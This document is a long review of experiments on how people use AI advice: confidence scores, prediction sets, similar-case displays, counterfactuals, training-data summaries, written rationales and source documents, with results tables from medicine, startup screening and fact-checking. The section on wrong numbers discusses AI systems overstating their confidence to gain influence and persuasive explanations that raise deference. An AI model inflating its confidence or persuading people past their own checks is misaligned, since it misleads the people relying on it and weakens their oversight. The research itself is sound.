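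This way of deciding works only as well as the user can judge when she is likely to be right. Holding firm when she is sure protects her from the AI's errors if she is right, but makes her miss a correction if she is wrong, whatever the AI's score. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found some support for this in the chest X-ray data. Among radiologists of similar skill, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI. A typical step up in calibration went with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, roughly the same size as the average gain. The difference was not statistically significant in several of the alternative analyses, including one with a stricter measure of calibration.

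People can also revise their estimates too much when an AI contradicts something they are sure of. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI labelled the person "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", without a confidence score. If such labels are right 80% of the time, an "over 21" label should raise an estimate of 50% to 80%, but an estimate of 5% to only about 17%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the label contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. Telling half of them how the AI was trained and how often it was right did not remove this pattern.

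This doesn't conflict with the puzzle experiment. A person who goes from 5% to 35% has changed her estimate a lot, but she would still give her original answer if she had to choose.

### When the numbers are wrong

If people defer to high scores, a system can gain influence by overstating its confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Three groups of 42 people guessed which city a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Only the AI's confidence scores differed between groups.

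| Average stated confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy (points) | Noticed that the scores were off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 | |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

Shifting the confidence scores by ten points in either direction removed roughly two-fifths of the benefit. On the researchers' measures, overreliance rose from 28% to 41% when the scores were too high, and underreliance rose from 73% to 83% when they were too low. These percentages do not appear to be simply the share of wrong advice people followed and the share of right advice they rejected, because the calibrated group adopted 57% of the advice overall. The changes are therefore more informative than the levels.

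Few people noticed the problem, and the three groups reported similar trust in the AI. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters recognised that the scores were off. But they lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, even though they could have adjusted for inflated scores by subtracting a few points. They rejected more good advice, so they did no better overall. Warning people that scores are unreliable can therefore lead them to rely on the AI too little instead of too much.

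Correcting confidence scores is better than warning people about them, but calibration may not be enough to change what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, gave online workers forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay a loan. Calibrating the model reduced its calibration error for rain from about nine percentage points to less than one, but this alone did not significantly improve the match between people's decisions and the forecasts. A further adjustment based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks, did. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, so if they react to 90% as though it were 80%, the software displays 90% when the calibrated forecast is 80%. The workers' stated trust did not change.

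Nizri and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which an AI that exaggerated its confidence improved people's accuracy. Both results make sense where underreliance is the main problem. But closer agreement with a forecast is deference, and an exaggerated score makes the calculation at the start of this section wrong. If the display shows 90% when the true figure is 80%, the doctor with the blood test starts from odds of 9 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. She arrives at 60% instead of 40%, and accepts a recommendation that she should have rejected.

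### Confidence stated by language models

In a further experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a probability for each option in a set of law-school admission questions, and compared showing these probabilities with other disclosures. They ran a similar comparison on the visual puzzles, using probabilities from a specialised image network. They chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and assigned 20 students to each disclosure.

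| Task and disclosure | Agreed with right advice | Found the right answer despite wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
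| Law questions, AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The middle column is stricter than a rejection rate because it does not count students who rejected wrong advice but then chose another wrong answer.

On the puzzles, probabilities seemed to protect better against errors, but the difference could be due to chance. The two groups also had advice from different models on different puzzles. On the law questions, probabilities were no better than the bare answer, and written explanations were clearly best. This is probably partly because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability, so its probabilities were little help in spotting errors. The image network spread its probabilities more widely. The written explanations may also have had an advantage because the researchers had asked the model to comment on every option, not only the one it chose.

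The students did not use all the information in the puzzle scores. Cohen and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the same group's answers, accepting the AI's choice if its probability was more than ten percentage points above the runner-up's and otherwise keeping the student's answer. The rule reached 69.5% accuracy, nine percentage points higher than the students. It agreed with 95% of the right advice but recovered from slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the students did (31%). As with the radiologists, using the score to choose between the AI's answer and the person's worked better than asking the person to weigh it.

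Confidence scores are even harder to use when they come from several systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams drawn from 23 experienced quiz players answered tournament questions, then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. The teams did well overall, and adopted a right AI answer far more often than they fell for a wrong one. But they were right only 52% of the time when they decided by comparing confidence scores, compared with 92% when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject. The 52% is a rough figure because teams went by the scores in only about one decision in 45. The agents came from different builders and had no common confidence scale, so an answer one system scored at 85% could be more likely to be right than one another system scored at 95%.

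### Prediction sets

Instead of scoring one answer, a system can list every answer it cannot rule out. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, works like this:

1. Run the model on past cases that it was not trained on and whose true answers are known.
2. Record the probability it gave to the true answer in each case.
3. Find a cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cut-off.

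If new patients resemble the past ones, about 90% of the lists will contain the true diagnosis, even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A long list shows the doctor that the case is uncertain and gives her alternatives to consider, which a low score for a single diagnosis does not.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) provides experimental evidence that people can use such lists effectively. It criticises an earlier comparison because the experimenters hand-picked the images, including some chosen to highlight cases where the model's top answer was wrong. Other researchers have proposed allowing experts to choose only from the list. That would prevent some human mistakes, but it would also stop experts from catching the error whenever the list omits the true answer.

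*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that it is unclear how a person should best use a prediction set. Suppose the set lists pneumonia and heart failure, and failing to treat pneumonia would do four times as much harm as treating it needlessly. The doctor should then treat if the probability of pneumonia is above 20%. The set is the same whether that probability is 90% or 12%, so she can't use it to decide whether to treat, as she could with a calibrated probability. It also gives her no starting probability to combine with her blood test. Prediction sets are the best choice for someone who wants to guard against the worst outcome, which not every medical decision requires.

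### Confident errors

A confidence score directs attention to doubtful cases, so it cannot expose errors that the system makes with high confidence. Better calibration does not remove this problem. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system makes 1,000 recommendations, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 60%. It will make 40 errors in the first group and 80 in the second. An expert who examines only the 200 doubtful cases can catch at most 80 of the 120 errors, whereas 200 cases chosen at random would contain only about 24. But she will miss the 40 high-confidence errors, and the income experiment suggests that she may accept them more readily than if she had seen no score.

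Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of frequent confident errors. Whenever the AI gave the right diagnosis the highest probability, they moved that probability to a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. The readers' median gain of 9.5 points became a loss of 6.3 points, and experts were susceptible as well as beginners. No calibrated system would behave like this, so the test exaggerates the everyday risk. It is closer to what a clinic might face if it used a system on patients or images very different from those in the training data, where scores can stay high as accuracy falls.

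An expert needs evidence about the case itself to catch a confident error. One question in the quiz tournament asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One of the two AI agents chose the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so a person can easily check that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen, but would have switched to carbon if it had followed the higher confidence score.

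## Experiments with similar cases, training-data summaries and known weaknesses

Similar past cases can give a doctor evidence that a confidence score lacks, and they bear directly on the recommendation the doctor is checking. Training-data summaries and error rates describe the system instead, and are the same for every patient of a given kind.

### How software finds similar cases

Before a neural network produces an answer, it converts the image into a long list of numbers, its *representation*. To find similar cases, the software compares these lists:

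1. Run the network on every past case and store the representations.
2. Run it on the new case.
3. Calculate the distance between the new representation and each stored one.
4. Show the cases at the smallest distances, usually with their diagnoses.

distance(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

If the new scan's representation is (2, 5), a past scan at (2, 4) is 1 away and a past scan at (5, 1) is 5 away. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

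Scans that are close by this measure may not look alike to a doctor. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists scored how similar retrieved chest CT scans looked to the originals. One gave 76% of them a 4 or 5, while the other scored only 53% that high. A network trained to classify learns whatever separates the diagnoses, which can differ considerably from what a person notices.

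### Why one-sided examples mislead

Suppose a system finds the 20 past cases most similar to a patient's X-ray and adopts the most common diagnosis among them. Eleven had pneumonia and nine had heart failure, so it recommends treating pneumonia and displays the five most similar pneumonia cases. The doctor would also see five pneumonia cases if all 20 had had pneumonia, so the display doesn't reveal that the cases were almost evenly split. A large archive nearly always contains a pneumonia case that resembles the patient's, even when the recommendation is wrong, so finding one is weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

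The software could instead show the nearest case of each diagnosis. If the heart-failure case looks at least as much like the patient as the pneumonia case does, the doctor has a reason to doubt the recommendation and can compare the two cases. But this display gives an unlikely diagnosis as much space as a likely one, so a vote of 20 to 0 can look close. It also becomes unwieldy when there are dozens of possible diagnoses.

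In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested such displays on online workers with no medical training. The workers had to tell butterflies from moths, or healthy chest X-rays from those showing pneumonia. They saw one past image for each label but not the AI's answer. For some workers, an ordinary classifier chose the images. For others, the classifier that chose them had also been trained on thousands of human judgements about which of two images looked more like a third.

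| Past images shown | Accuracy, butterflies and moths | Accuracy, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random image with each label | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest with each label, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest with each label, network trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Same network, nearest with the AI's label and furthest with the other | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The ordinary classifier was about 97% accurate by itself, but the nearest cases it retrieved were no more useful than random ones in the X-ray task and were harmful in the insect task. A developer therefore can't assume that an accurate model will retrieve useful examples.

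The design in the last row produced the highest accuracy but is the worst for checking the AI. One image closely resembles the patient's and the other looks nothing like it, so the worker picks the AI's label without being shown it. When the AI is wrong, the display steers people towards its error. Liu and colleagues used this design only to test the network, and warn that using it in practice may be unethical. Because they hid the AI's answer throughout, the experiment shows which examples help people classify images, but not which help them reject wrong advice.

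*Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers some indirect support for showing users evidence against the AI's recommendation. When users' trust was high, explanations arguing against the AI's answer cut overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. The benefit was smaller when these counter-arguments appeared every time, and in one setting, users with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-arguments than when they saw none. A display that always includes the nearest case of every diagnosis could lose its effect in the same way.

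### Outlining the parts that match

Even a well-chosen case doesn't show the reader which similarities the software used. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built image classifiers that outline the matching parts. Their software first finds the 50 past images most similar overall to the new one. It then divides each image into a grid of 49 patches, pairs patches in the new image with patches in each past image, and reorders the 50 by how well the five best pairs match. The most common label among the top 20 becomes the AI's label. Users see up to five past images that have this label, with the matching patches outlined. The explanation is faithful in that these matches determined the order.

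About 60 people per display, not selected for expertise, judged whether the AI had named a bird correctly. The AI was wrong half the time.

| Display | Accepts right label | Rejects wrong label | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score only | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Plus similar cases | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| Plus similar cases with outlines, first method | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 1.04 | −0.51 |
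| Plus similar cases with outlines, second method | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

People deferred more to the AI when they saw similar cases without outlines, as the one-sidedness argument would predict, and less when they saw them with outlines. In one example, the AI mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw similar cases without outlines accepted the label, and all three who saw outlines rejected it.

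It is less clear whether the outlines improved discrimination. Plain similar cases had the highest d′ but the smallest gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong labels (30 percentage points, compared with 39 for the second method). The two measures rank the methods differently partly because d′ rises steeply as a rate approaches 100%. Each classifier also made different errors on different images.

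Nguyen and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, showing similar cases from the same classifiers with and without the outlines. Adding the outlines raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.6% with the first method and from 65.7% to 69.7% with the second. On photographs of everyday objects, however, outlines made no significant difference. People already knew what these objects looked like, and those who saw no past images were the most accurate.

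### Similar cases and prototypes in clinicians' hands

Radiologists have tried systems that retrieve similar cases mainly for lung diseases that are hard to tell apart. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation* reports a test in which eight radiologists read 108 chest CT scans, half with the system and half without. They diagnosed 42.2% correctly with it and 34.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.083). With the system, they also read 31% faster but looked up additional information more often.

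A smaller study with three readers, *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, found a similar trend, from 35.7% to 53.6%. Readers with the system spent 50 seconds less reading each scan and 50 seconds more on research, so they shifted time to checking but saved none overall.

The largest gains were among beginners. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, three novices went from 18%, 28% and 44% correct to 84%, 82% and 90%. They marked the abnormal region themselves and could then consult a built-in textbook and filter the results by clinical details such as smoking. The system thus supplied much of the knowledge they lacked, only part of it through similar cases. Like the dermatology trial in which a gallery of similar images did not improve accuracy, these studies report how often readers were right but not how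 often they caught a misleading retrieval.

A *prototype* is a typical example, or part of one, that a model compares with the new case to reach its answer. A prototype explanation for an ultrasound might amount to "this looks like a fetus at 30 weeks". In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested such a model with nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician. The ten participants estimated the age of a fetus from each of 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with prototypes and heat maps as well.

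| | Average error (days) | Confidence (out of 5) | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 | 3.18 | |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 | 3.33 | 65.8% |
| With estimate and prototypes | 14.3 | 3.39 | 69.2% |

Appropriate reliance means relying on the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's own and not relying on it when it is worse. The prototypes significantly raised only confidence. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians who simply copied its estimates would have had a lower average error than any in the table.

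Participants reacted very differently to the prototypes, which the averages don't show. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the prototypes appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who found the prototypes helpful tended to improve, but neither experience nor prior attitudes to AI predicted which participants these would be. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus. Some found that the model's comparisons did not match how they judged age by eye.

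### What would have changed the answer

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The infection model in the earlier Shapley value example put a patient's risk at 70%, but would have put it at 20% without her fever. If the system flags patients whose risk is above 50%, one counterfactual explanation is that it would not have flagged her without the fever.

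A doctor who reads this counterfactual might retake the patient's temperature, in case the patient had just finished a hot drink. If the fever is real, she learns only the model's cutoff, because a counterfactual, like a heat map, adds no new evidence about the patient.

Lee and Chew, in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, hoped that counterfactuals would make people think harder before agreeing with an AI. Seven stroke therapists and ten lay people watched videos of stroke survivors raising a cup to the mouth, and rated how far the arm moved and whether the patient compensated by leaning or using other joints. After their first answer, they saw the AI's score with its three most important features. In another set of videos, they also saw counterfactuals, such as how much smaller the shoulder and elbow movements would have to be for a lower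 score. In each set, the AI was right on three assessments and wrong on five.

| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 11 fewer of 35 (−31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) |
| Right advice accepted | 6 fewer of 21 (−29 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (−13 points) |
| Time per assessment | +21 seconds | +17 seconds |

Lee and Chew emphasise the drop in overreliance. But therapists' acceptance of right advice fell by almost as much as their acceptance of wrong advice, so the counterfactuals mainly made them less deferential. This helped because most of the advice was wrong. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the same change in behaviour would prevent about 6 therapist errors in every 100 assessments and cause about 23. It would cause more errors than it prevented if the AI were right more than about 52% of the time. For lay people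 that threshold is about 81%, and their results look more like an improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

The evidence is thin either way, because seven therapists judged three correct recommendations each and no participant saw the AI's score without an explanation. Wrong advice still lowered participants' performance compared with their own first answers. On the F1 score, a 100-point measure of accuracy, therapists lost 8.6 points when shown features alone and 2.8 when shown counterfactuals, while lay people lost 18 and 14.

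Counterfactuals can also make people rely on an AI more. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single one. People who saw these ranges relied on the AI more than people who saw no explanation, but the effect vanished when the researchers hid key features of the case. The two experiments had different comparison groups, so their results don't contradict each other.

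### What a training-data summary can support

Some laws require developers to publish model documentation, which often describes the training data. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, studied how ordinary users react to such descriptions, written as questions and answers in five categories. They first interviewed 17 people about a prototype. All 17 liked it, according to Anik's account of the project, *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, and nine had not known that AI systems could have fairness problems. A second study covered four imagined systems and suggested that the descriptions can affect how trustworthy people judge a system to be and help them assess its fairness.

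Both studies measured participants' opinions, not how much they relied on the AI. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt discuss the pitfalls of training-data explanations and propose warning labels and explicit statements of what an explanation is not meant to do.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a training-data summary helps professionals catch a system's errors. The closest work examines individual training cases. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) designed an introductory session in which health professionals explore the training examples most similar to a given exercise video to prepare for working with the AI. The session shows them what the model learned from, but not who was missing from the data.

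### An 84-year-old patient

Suppose a system flags pneumonia on the chest X-ray of an 84-year-old woman. According to its documentation, only 150 of the 10,000 patients in the training data were over 80.

Suppose an AI system detects pneumonia in a very old woman's chest X-ray, and its training-data summary shows few patients her age. Her doctor can conclude that the system had few opportunities to learn how pneumonia looks in very old patients. If the developer tested it on a similar mix of ages, its published accuracy of 92% is almost no evidence of how accurate it is for patients her age. Both are good reasons for the doctor to examine the X-ray more carefully.

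The doctor can't conclude from the summary that the recommendation is wrong, or even less reliable than usual. Pneumonia may look much the same at 84 as at 60, in which case the system could have learned what it needed from younger patients. Conversely, a system trained on thousands of very old patients could still do badly if their X-rays are harder to read. The doctor also can't tell whether the system tends to miss pneumonia in this age group or diagnose it when it's absent, so she doesn't know which way to correct.

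An error rate for the group would tell her more. Suppose the developer tested the system on 200 patients over 80, with these results:

| | System flags pneumonia | System finds no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has pneumonia | 20 | 30 |
| Patient does not | 30 | 120 |

The system was right in 140 of 200 cases (70%), compared with 92% overall. It was right in 120 of the 150 cases where it found no pneumonia (80%), but in only 20 of the 50 where it flagged pneumonia (40%). If the doctor's patients resemble those in the test, this flag is more likely to be wrong than right. She therefore has much more reason to check it carefully than she would for a younger patient.

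She also needs to know how many patients the developer tested. If the 70% came from 20 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 86%. With 200 people, it would run from about 63% to 76%.

Knowing the error rate helps her tell the system's correct answers from its wrong ones across all her patients, because she now doubts the system more where it fails more often. Within the group, the error rate doesn't help her tell the 20 correct flags from the 30 false ones. For that she needs evidence about this woman, such as her symptoms, an earlier X-ray or a blood test.

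### Telling people where the system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether people can use such figures. They recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Each worker judged 30 items, either alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and notes about its weaknesses. The AI was 95% accurate on the 20 ordinary items. The other ten came from two difficult groups of five, on which it was 40% and 20% accurate. The notes appeared only beside the difficult items, with wording such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

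The notes clearly helped workers catch errors in one of the six difficult groups, two similar species of woodpecker. Workers who saw only the AI's answer were less accurate on these birds than workers with no AI, and the notes eliminated this drop in accuracy. On hotel reviews, workers with the notes were more accurate than workers without AI, but only because they followed the AI on ordinary reviews, where it was usually right. On satellite images, where workers were already about 90% accurate alone, overall accuracy did not change. The notes did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

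The most puzzling result is that the notes brought no significant improvement on the difficult hotel reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, anyone who always chooses the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. The workers evidently didn't do this, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that they did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. The woodpecker note was easier to act on because it named the two species that the AI confused, and the worker could look at the bird again.

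Professionals may not discover a system's weaknesses through experience. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated simulated patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a drug. The outcomes showed that the classification made no difference, but most physicians kept giving the drug more often to the patients labelled sensitive and judged it more effective for them. They did so even in an experiment in which the drug did not work for anyone.

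Training can teach people more explicitly when to trust an AI. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, gave online workers nine practice questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After each question, workers saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. In the test, they could hand a question to the AI but could not see its answer first.

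The trained workers scored about the same as an untrained group who could see the AI's answers (58.2 against 57.6 out of 100). The half of the trained workers who had written accurate rules scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. Understanding the weakness may have caused the difference, or more able workers may have been better at both tasks. Even workers with accurate rules often failed to follow them.

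In a follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues used software to find situations in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe those situations as rules. Workers learned the rules before the test. When they looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, this training raised their accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%, compared with 79.0% for the AI alone. The training made no difference on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Showing the rules as advice during the test, with or without the training, brought no significant gain on either task.

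All the workers in the follow-up, trained or not, also saw a card describing the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the card helped. The card said that the road photographs came from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it listed the AI's accuracy by category, including 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for one to four and 86% for none. Those three categories would have been hard to use, since a worker who knew which one applied would already know whether the photograph contained a traffic light. Categories based on age don't have this problem, because a doctor knows that her patient is 84 before she knows the diagnosis.

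## Experiments with written reasoning and source documents

A doctor can learn from an error rate that a case needs a closer look, but not what to look for. Written reasoning can give her specific things to check by linking the recommendation to particular facts about the patient. But the reasoning comes from the same model as the recommendation, may leave out what produced the answer, and usually reads well whether or not it is true. A source document takes longer to read, but she can judge it without trusting the model's account of it.

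### Screening startups with and without a rationale

Some of the best evidence about professionals comes from a startup competition. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which funds startups that tackle social problems and rejects about half of its applicants at a first screening. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 health challenge and had the language model GPT-4 judge each one on five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners regard three of these as matters of fact, such as whether the startup has at least a prototype, and two as matters of opinion, such as whether the idea deserves a reviewer's time. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 applications and rejecting 28.

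The 228 evaluators were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students. Each was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. They could always read the full application, and a timer allowed two and a half minutes per application.

| Evaluators agreed with GPT-4 when it recommended | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
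|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Rejecting on a matter of fact | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Rejecting on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Evaluators in the "No AI" column never saw GPT-4's verdict, so those figures are how often they reached the same verdict on their own. The recommendation alone had a large effect on agreement in every case. Adding the rationale increased agreement only when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of opinion, by another 12 points (p = 0.006).

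The effects of GPT-4's recommendation and rationale did not differ significantly between experts and students, either overall or when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application. When it recommended passing one, the rationale mainly affected the students. Experts also decided more consistently than students in the two conditions without a rationale.

Agreement alone doesn't show how often evaluators followed bad advice, but Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives figures for this in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 rejected an application that human experts rated highly, evaluators overruled it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time if they also saw the rationale.

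Evaluators overruled about 40% of all GPT-4's rejections, right or wrong, when given the bare recommendation, and 35% when given the rationale. If these figures cover the same decisions as the percentages above, evaluators with the bare recommendation overruled wrong rejections twice as often as rejections in general, while those with the rationale overruled wrong rejections hardly more often than any others. The rationale would then have both raised deference and removed most of the evaluators' ability to tell bad rejections from good ones. But GPT-4 rejected only 28 applications, and only some of those wrongly, so a handful of startups could account for the change.

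Records of mouse clicks suggest how this might happen. When evaluators saw a recommendation to reject on a matter of opinion, without a rationale, those who clicked around the application more were more likely to reject it. The researchers think these evaluators were looking for the reason themselves, and that a rationale removed the need to look. On matters of fact, evaluators who were given a rationale were more likely to overrule GPT-4 if they clicked more. Evaluators chose how much to click, so the records can't show that closer reading caused either decision.

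### Four experts as the standard of truth

Nobody knew which startups would succeed, so the researchers needed another standard for calling a rejection wrong. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that they used the opinion of four human experts.

Four experts can split evenly. Suppose that each proposal has a right answer and that each expert, judging independently, finds it 80% of the time. They would split two against two on about 15% of proposals, or seven of the 48. The rule for settling those ties could move several proposals from "wrongly rejected" to "rightly rejected". The experts may also share the evaluators' tastes, so if both groups undervalue an unconventional idea, rejecting it counts as correct.

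The number of AI errors also depends on the threshold for rejection. The researchers had GPT-4 reject any application that it gave less than a 75% chance of meeting a criterion. They chose that threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, to screen out more than half of the applications. A lower threshold would have produced fewer rejections, and so fewer wrong rejections supported by a rationale.

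The reported results changed between versions of the study. In the first, evaluators given bare recommendations selected better startups than those given rationales as well or those working alone. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions and found that both AI groups did better than people working alone, with no difference in quality between the two. In the 2026 version, according to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), bare recommendations improved decisions compared with people working alone, but recommendations with rationales did not. Adding a rationale did not improve decisions in any version. That conclusion is safer than any estimate of how much harm the rationales did.

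*Innovating with Generative AI* suggests that organisations screening ideas should withhold rationales altogether. Whether they should depends on which errors do more harm, because Okoone reports that the rationales also reduced the number of weak startups that evaluators let through. A bank screening for fraud might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases, but a fund looking for unusual ideas probably would not accept more wrong rejections. In both cases, any benefit would come from making people stricter, which an organisation could do more openly by changing its threshold.

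In Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the researchers describe the mechanism as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

### More agreement, little more accuracy

In other experiments too, written explanations changed what people accepted more than how well they judged it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large behavioural experiment, varied how persuasive the explanations were. Explanations made people rely on the AI's predictions somewhat more, but they did not substantially change accuracy at any level of persuasiveness, compared with the predictions alone. The most persuasive versions showed early signs of making decisions worse.

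*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations in which a language model turns SHAP values into prose. The explanations did not detectably improve accuracy, but they changed people's confidence regardless of what the text said. The paper suggests that when a case looks unlike the training data, the system should show a separate warning before the prose, because fluent writing can obscure uncertainty.

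In a visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students recovered from fewer of the AI's errors with written explanations than with probabilities. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts that the study first appeared as *The Persuasion Paradox* and that an August 2026 revision dropped the word "persuasion". The revision reports that differences in recovery across the four kinds of support were not significant (p = .055). Written explanations also did best on the law questions, so the study doesn't support a general rule against them.

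A larger experiment measured the effects separately for right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 online participants to assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also read written explanations. The AI was right 75% of the time.

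| | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |

With an AI that is right three times in four, these rates imply that participants got about 62% of cases right without explanations and 65% with them. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. The explanations improved accuracy, as Mishra and colleagues report, but people corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors. The same changes in behaviour would raise accuracy with any AI that is right more than about a third of the time.

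Splitting the advice into an assessment of the photographs and an assessment of the specifications changed participants' behaviour only when the two agreed. Participants then followed the combined advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its two assessments agreed or not. The researchers had expected the split to help most when the assessments disagreed, because participants would see a conflict that the combined advice hid.

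This response might be more sensible outside the experiment, because agreement between two sources of evidence often makes a conclusion more likely, and designers of such systems usually treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It is more worrying that visible disagreement had no effect. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

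### Documents that people can open

A written explanation is weak evidence until the reader checks it against something else. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers each assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, the workers saw an AI's true-or-false verdict and its stated certainty, and they could check the verdict against the two documents the AI had used. The AI was wrong on half the claims.

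One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false. One document showed that the claim came from a distorted quotation. The original said that a badly placed windmill might never generate the energy used to build it, but that one on a good site could do so within three years. A reader can check the AI's judgment by reading that passage.

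Workers chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no explanation, an explanation of the verdict, or an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents.

| | Used right verdict | Declined wrong verdict | d′ | c | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 64.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 | 83% |
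| Plus explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 60.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 | 57% |
| Plus explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 67.9% | 1.03 | −0.05 | 55% |

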